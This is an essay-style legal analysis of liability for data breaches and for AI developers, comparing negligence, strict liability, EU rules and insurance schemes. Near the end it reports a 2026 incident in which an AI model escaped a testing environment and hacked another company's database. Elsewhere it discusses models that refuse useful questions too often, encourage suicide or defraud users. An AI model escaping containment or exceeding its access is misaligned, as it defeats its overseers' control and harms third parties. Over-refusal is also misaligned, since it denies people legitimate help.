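In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied the court records of more than 230 federal breach suits from 2000 to 2010. The odds that a breached firm would be sued were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the firm offered free credit monitoring. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss. These are correlations, but they fit the view that harm largely determined which suits were worth bringing.

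In 2018, Solove and Citron reached a similar conclusion from the decisions. They wrote that most cases included evidence that the defendant had failed to take reasonable care, yet most were decided on whether the plaintiffs had suffered harm. In one case, thieves had accessed a system at the shoe retailer DSW that held the financial data of 96,000 customers, and the court found no injury because nobody had yet misused the data. This weakens the case for Citron's 2007 proposal, because if most suits fail for lack of harm, removing the need to prove carelessness would not save them.

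They answered that risk and anxiety are themselves harm. A victim who fears that a thief has damaged her credit record may put off looking for a house or a job. Courts already compensate emotional distress in other privacy cases. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won $115 million in compensatory damages from the website Gawker over a sex video, while courts dismiss anxiety over a stolen Social Security number as no harm. The comparison shows that courts can set damages for distress, though most people would find the video far more distressing than the stolen number.

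Risk is easier to measure. About one in four breach victims suffers identity theft within a year, more than twice the rate among people without a recent breach, according to *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*. Over half the identity theft among breach victims is therefore above the normal level. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a court could reasonably infer that a given theft probably came from a recent breach, but it couldn't tell which one if the victim had been in several.

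The Supreme Court made the argument from risk harder to use in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a false entry that no outside business had seen was not a concrete injury, and a risk of future harm did not by itself justify damages. To decide whether an intangible injury is concrete, judges now ask whether it closely resembles a harm courts have traditionally recognised.

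Breach victims can sometimes pass this test. In Black v. IEC Group, decided in October 2026, an employee of a health plan administrator had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of members' medical claims to other members. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the disclosure alone gave the plaintiffs standing because it resembled a breach of confidence. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing*, stress that the court relied on the sensitivity of health data and the administrator's alleged promises to protect it. The court did not decide whether the administrator was liable, or whether a hacker's access to a system is enough for standing without evidence that he viewed or took the data.

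This fits poorly with Citron's rule, because section 24(a) favours strangers over customers, while an injury modelled on breach of confidence favours people who entrusted their data to the defendant. The woman in the broker's files has the stronger claim to strict liability but, unless a thief has already used her number, perhaps the weaker case for standing in federal court. She could sue in a state court, where the federal standing rule does not apply, but large class actions often end up in federal court because defendants can move them there.

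Even plaintiffs with standing may collect little. A federal judge in California has refused to expand a class action over a breach at the software vendor Accellion beyond nominal damages, Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports. The Ninth Circuit also made class actions in general harder in January 2026, when it held in Healy v. Milliman that every member of a class seeking damages needs evidence of standing before trial, according to Blank Rome's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Class Member Standing in Healy v. Milliman*.

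### Reasonable care and the alternatives

No American court appears to have treated data storage as an abnormally dangerous activity. Negligence remains the usual claim, and plaintiffs pleaded it in more than 90% of breach class actions in 2017 and 2018, according to figures LaBranche cites. In the Rivers Casino case, a ransomware group had allegedly stolen about 2.5 terabytes of files and published them. The judge allowed the negligence claim to proceed, partly because the plaintiffs alleged misuse of the same kinds of information the casino had lost. The judge dismissed six other theories, including breach of confidence and invasion of privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider mentions no claim of abnormally dangerous activity among them.

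William McGeveran thinks negligence is sufficient. Critics call the duty to secure data "an unknown (and unknowable) standard". In *The Duty of Data Security*, McGeveran found agreement among fourteen legal and industry sources, which answers that complaint but doesn't solve the problems of proof and residual risk. Kevin Alden returned to the stricter rule in *Strict Liability for the Information Age* (2021).

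European law addresses the problem of proof without imposing strict liability. In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, and personal data on more than six million people appeared online. One of them sued for about €510, saying they feared the data would be misused. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-340/21 that the data holder must prove its security was appropriate, although a breach alone does not prove that it was inadequate. The holder can't escape liability merely because criminals caused the breach, and a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. If the agency proves that its security was appropriate, the victims bear their own losses.

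*Economic Justice via Public Insurance* proposes taking breaches almost entirely out of the courts, starting in California. Companies would pay premiums based on their size, the data they hold and how well they protect it. After a breach, a state agency would presume that everyone in the affected system had lost data and pay them automatically, unless the company had clear and convincing evidence otherwise. In return, the company would be immune from further claims over the breach.

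| | Was the data holder careless? | Did this breach cause the harm? | What loss counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | Victim must prove it | Victim must prove it | Concrete harm; many states exclude purely financial loss |
| Citron's rule | Irrelevant | Victim must prove it | Financial loss, if courts extend the doctrine |
| EU law after C-340/21 | Data holder must prove its security was appropriate | Victim must prove it | Includes well-founded fear of misuse |
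| Public insurance | Irrelevant | Victim need not prove it | A payment based on the data exposed |

The proposal borrows from workers' compensation, which replaced negligence suits over workplace injuries early in the twentieth century. In 2019, 63% of what employers paid into that system reached injured workers, compared with an average of 46% of the money spent on tort claims. But an injured worker usually knows where the accident happened and has medical bills as evidence. A breach fund would pay millions of people who never suffer any loss, so its payments could be far too small for the few who lose thousands of dollars. The proposal allows for extra help in severe cases, but the agency would then have to examine individual losses again.

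## The same choice of rule for AI developers

Citron wrote about firms that store dangerous information. Legal scholars have since faced the same choice between negligence and strict liability for companies whose products act at a distance or on their own. Several of her arguments recur in that debate, and the fullest reply to them is also relevant to her case against data brokers.

### Devices that companies control remotely

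Crootof's *The Internet of Torts* (2019) examines products that a company can alter or switch off after customers take them home. Some American car lenders install devices that stop a car from starting, and activate them days after a missed payment. Press reports describe parents who could not take their children to the emergency room, and cars that shut down while idling at an intersection.

Crootof cites *Reservoirs of Danger* in a footnote listing works on technology and the history of tort law. Her own history gives less reason than Citron's to expect strict liability. When industrial machines began injuring large numbers of strangers, she writes, American courts moved from something like strict liability to negligence, which made industry harder to sue. When mass production later separated manufacturers from their customers, courts made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products.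 On this account, a new technology can prompt courts to change the rule, but it doesn't determine whether they choose strict liability or negligence.

Like Citron's broker, the companies in Crootof's examples impose risks that their victims don't impose on them, and Crootof cites George Fletcher on the unfairness of this. Yet her main remedy is a duty to interfere with a device only when it is reasonably safe. She would consider a presumption of strict liability where a company changes its policy for its own benefit. The milder rule makes sense for her cases because switching off a car is a deliberate act, and a court can ask whether the lender should have done it. Her victims, unlike the people in a broker's files, have agreed to terms of service that usually warn of remote changes and disclaim liability for them, and this contract is their main obstacle.

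### The case for strict liability

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI are abnormally dangerous activities. Developers admit that they don't fully understand what their systems can do, so a victim would struggle to prove which harms a careful developer should have foreseen. Strict liability would not require that proof. Henson limits the rule to injuries to people, land and personal property, which leaves out purely financial losses.

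Henson's test case is a widely used program that selected patients for extra care and favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that it arguably meets the Restatement's six factors, but for AI she would drop two: whether the activity is in common use and whether it suits its location. Common usage is the main reason that driving isn't classed as abnormally dangerous, so a test without it could cover far more than she intends.

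Her insurance proposal is stronger. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every American nuclear operator must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, all the licensed operators contribute to the rest, up to a cap. For the most serious accidents they also waive their defences, so victims need to prove only causation and damages. A similar scheme for AI would give victims more money than one developer's policy could provide, while limiting what each developer could lose. But nuclear operators also need a licence from a federal regulator, so their example doesn't show that liability and insurance are enough without regulation.

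Gabriel Weil, who used car trips and dogs to explain activity levels, applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. His main critic, Ramakrishnan, reports two of his arguments in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). First, some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent, so a negligence court cannot point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Second, a victim who shows that the developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented her injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model produced its answer.

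Weil also proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss, to deal with catastrophes too large for any developer to pay for. If a smaller accident revealed such a risk, a court would make the developer pay for that risk while the developer still had the money.

Henson starts from Rylands itself, and Weil starts from the economics of activity levels. Their arguments are better described as parallel to Citron's than as influenced by hers.

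### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adapted to many uses. He imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to repay the wallet's owner, though few people would expect the same of a textbook's author. Because a foundation model has so many uses, its developer would also find it hard to foresee the possible misuses or insure against them.

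The larger problem is that under strict liability a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but be paid for only part of the good. In the example of the invented data broker, the business earns $1.2 million a year and costs $1.6 million in security and remaining harm, so strict liability seemed right to close or shrink it. But if its records also help banks catch impostors, saving other people $0.5 million a year that the broker cannot charge for, the business produces $1.7 million in benefits for the same $1.6 million in costs and is worth keeping. The broker would still lose $400,000 a year under strict liability and close, whereas it would survive under negligence.

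An English judge took the opposite view in Powell v. Fall (1880). If a dangerous machine can't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, he said, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". He left out the gain to outsiders, which the new figure represents. If that gain were less than $0.4 million, closing the broker would still be right.

Weil proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits. A subsidy of $0.5 million would leave the broker with a profit of $100,000 after it paid for all the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not correct a developer's decisions about individual answers. Suppose users ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. Most benefit from the answer, but a few use it to harm themselves. A strictly liable developer has a reason to make the model refuse too often, however large its subsidy, because each refusal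 still reduces its liability. This is a good argument about AI, but it matters less for a data broker, which makes few decisions of this kind, although somebody would still have to measure the outside benefit.

The argument also does not solve the fairness problem. Outsiders gain $0.5 million from the broker while the people in its files lose $1 million. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the two parties, partly because he thinks it may matter less when the risks are enormous. That is a reasonable position on biological weapons, but it applies less well to data breaches, where a victim may have to clear a false loan from her credit record.

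A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would spare the programming teacher, but courts would struggle with a model that finds software flaws, which helps both attackers and the people who repair them. The Restatement (Third) also excludes activities in common usage from this kind of strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to become more common as more developers acquire them.

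### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Weil's first argument assumes that negligence courts examine only the precautions around an activity. Ramakrishnan disagrees because courts do ask whether a company should have sold a product at all, even though they don't ask whether a driver's trip was worthwhile. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that released a dangerous model and then pleaded that nobody could have prevented the model's behaviour would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence, and those he studied claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

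Lance is persuasive about reckless releases, but a drug too harmful for anyone to take is an extreme case, and many models will do more good than harm. Releasing such a model is reasonable, so under negligence the victims of any accidents that still happen recover nothing. Citron made the same complaint about negligence when data holders are careful, and Lance doesn't answer it. Negligence also doesn't help much in deciding scale, such as whether a broker should hold 1,000,000 records or 500,000.

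### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability works badly when a company can't pay for the harm it might do. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better, because a developer that took reasonable care can keep its assets even after a catastrophe. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The expected losses in this table follow from his figures.

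| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $0.2 billion | $5 million |

The public would be best off if the developer spent $200 million, because the last $150 million prevents $800 million in expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would spend only $10 million, because its spending and expected loss would then total $60 million, compared with $75 million if it spent $50 million and $205 million if it spent $200 million.

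Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the two more expensive programmes, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak for the most expensive one. If courts accept nothing less than $200 million as reasonable care, the developer does better to spend $10 million and risk losing everything. Even if $10 million would certainly count as careless, the developer would spend $50 million only if it thought a court was more than 60% likely to accept that as enough. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if courts may accept less safety than the public needs.

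Weil's proposal for punitive damages and Henson's for shared insurance deal with the problem more directly, but both require someone to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

### Reasons not to look for danger

Under either rule, a company may prefer not to study its own product. A test that reveals a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew.

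Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes part of this problem worse. A developer can run a model on its own servers and log what users do, or it can publish the model for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the logs make the attack much easier to trace to the model, which gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier option of publishing. Under negligence, a court might decide that publishing was itself careless. Strict liability removes that deterrent, because the developer's care is irrelevant and the victim's only difficulty is proving causation.

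Data brokers would be similarly tempted under Citron's rule not to record who had opened each file, because such records would help victims trace thefts back to the broker. Under negligence, however, a broker's failure to keep these records could count against it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that negligence is worse in another respect, because a company's records of known risks can help prove fault.

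Evidence of fault can also help a victim prove causation, because courts often accept weaker proof that the defendant caused the harm when they have strong evidence that the defendant was careless. Ramakrishnan gives this answer to Weil's point about skipped safety tests. He suggests, more speculatively, that judges might dismiss more cases for lack of causation if fault no longer mattered.

### Negligence with a malfunction doctrine

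Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness is sometimes too heavy a burden for victims, so he would add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could treat a model's behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a crime or a deliberate tort had a person done it, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. He would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm, for example when a model defrauds someone.

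This answers much of Geistfeld's argument about proof while still giving careful developers a defence. It would suit data breaches less well, because a breach is weaker evidence of carelessness than a chatbot urging suicide is. For breaches, the stronger version would resemble the European rule that the data holder must prove its security was appropriate.

For the largest risks, Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule is enough. He wants laws that make developers investigate and reduce dangers in advance, with independent experts or officials checking their work. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind as dangerous capabilities emerged. His plan relies on legislatures, which Citron expected to do little.

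### Stolen weights and released models

The reservoir comparison fits some AI accidents much better than others. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an insider steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill many people. Like Rylands, the developer has gathered something dangerous for its own purposes and failed to contain it. The victims are strangers who suffer physical harm, so neither the economic loss rule nor the exclusion for people who seek a benefit from the activity applies to them.

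After the weights escape, a thief still has to misuse them elsewhere before they cause harm. But that misuse is the main danger in storing such weights, as it is in storing Social Security numbers.

Ramakrishnan would apply negligence here too, and cites a 2008 Florida decision that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. But his argument about outside benefits is much weaker in this case. Making developers pay for thefts gives them no reason to make a model refuse useful questions. It does make a dangerous model more expensive to keep, just as strict liability would make a large database more expensive to keep.

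Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. No thief was involved, and Justice Blackburn's comparison with cattle that wander off and eat a neighbour's corn may fit this escape better than the reservoir does.

A developer that releases a model to the public supplies it on purpose, so nothing has escaped. A criminal who then misuses the model makes an independent choice, which was the basis of Szabo's causation objection. American courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item, such as a gun, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Negligence seems the better rule for these cases, since it can still hold a developer liable for ignoring clear warnings or leaving out standard safeguards. The distinction between escape and deliberate supply is a problem for Citron's comparison,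 because ChoicePoint sold its records to the fraudsters, so they didn't escape either.

### The law in late 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. If it is, plaintiffs could bring some claims for defects without proving carelessness. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and let the case proceed. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle. Even if other courts follow that ruling, product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover stolen weights or a model that a developer uses only internally.

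State legislatures have done more than Citron's theory would predict. A California statute bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, although New York's takes effect only on 1 January 2027. None of these laws makes developers strictly liable.

The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. If an obvious malfunction caused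 the damage during foreseeable use, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it, much as in Ramakrishnan's stronger doctrine. A developer is not liable under the directive for a model it never put on the market, even if someone steals the model's weights.

The directive lets people claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally, but not for a leak or a purely financial loss. If defective software erases a family's photographs, the manufacturer may have to pay to restore them. But the family must rely on data protection law if a thief uses a flaw in the software to copy their identity numbers.
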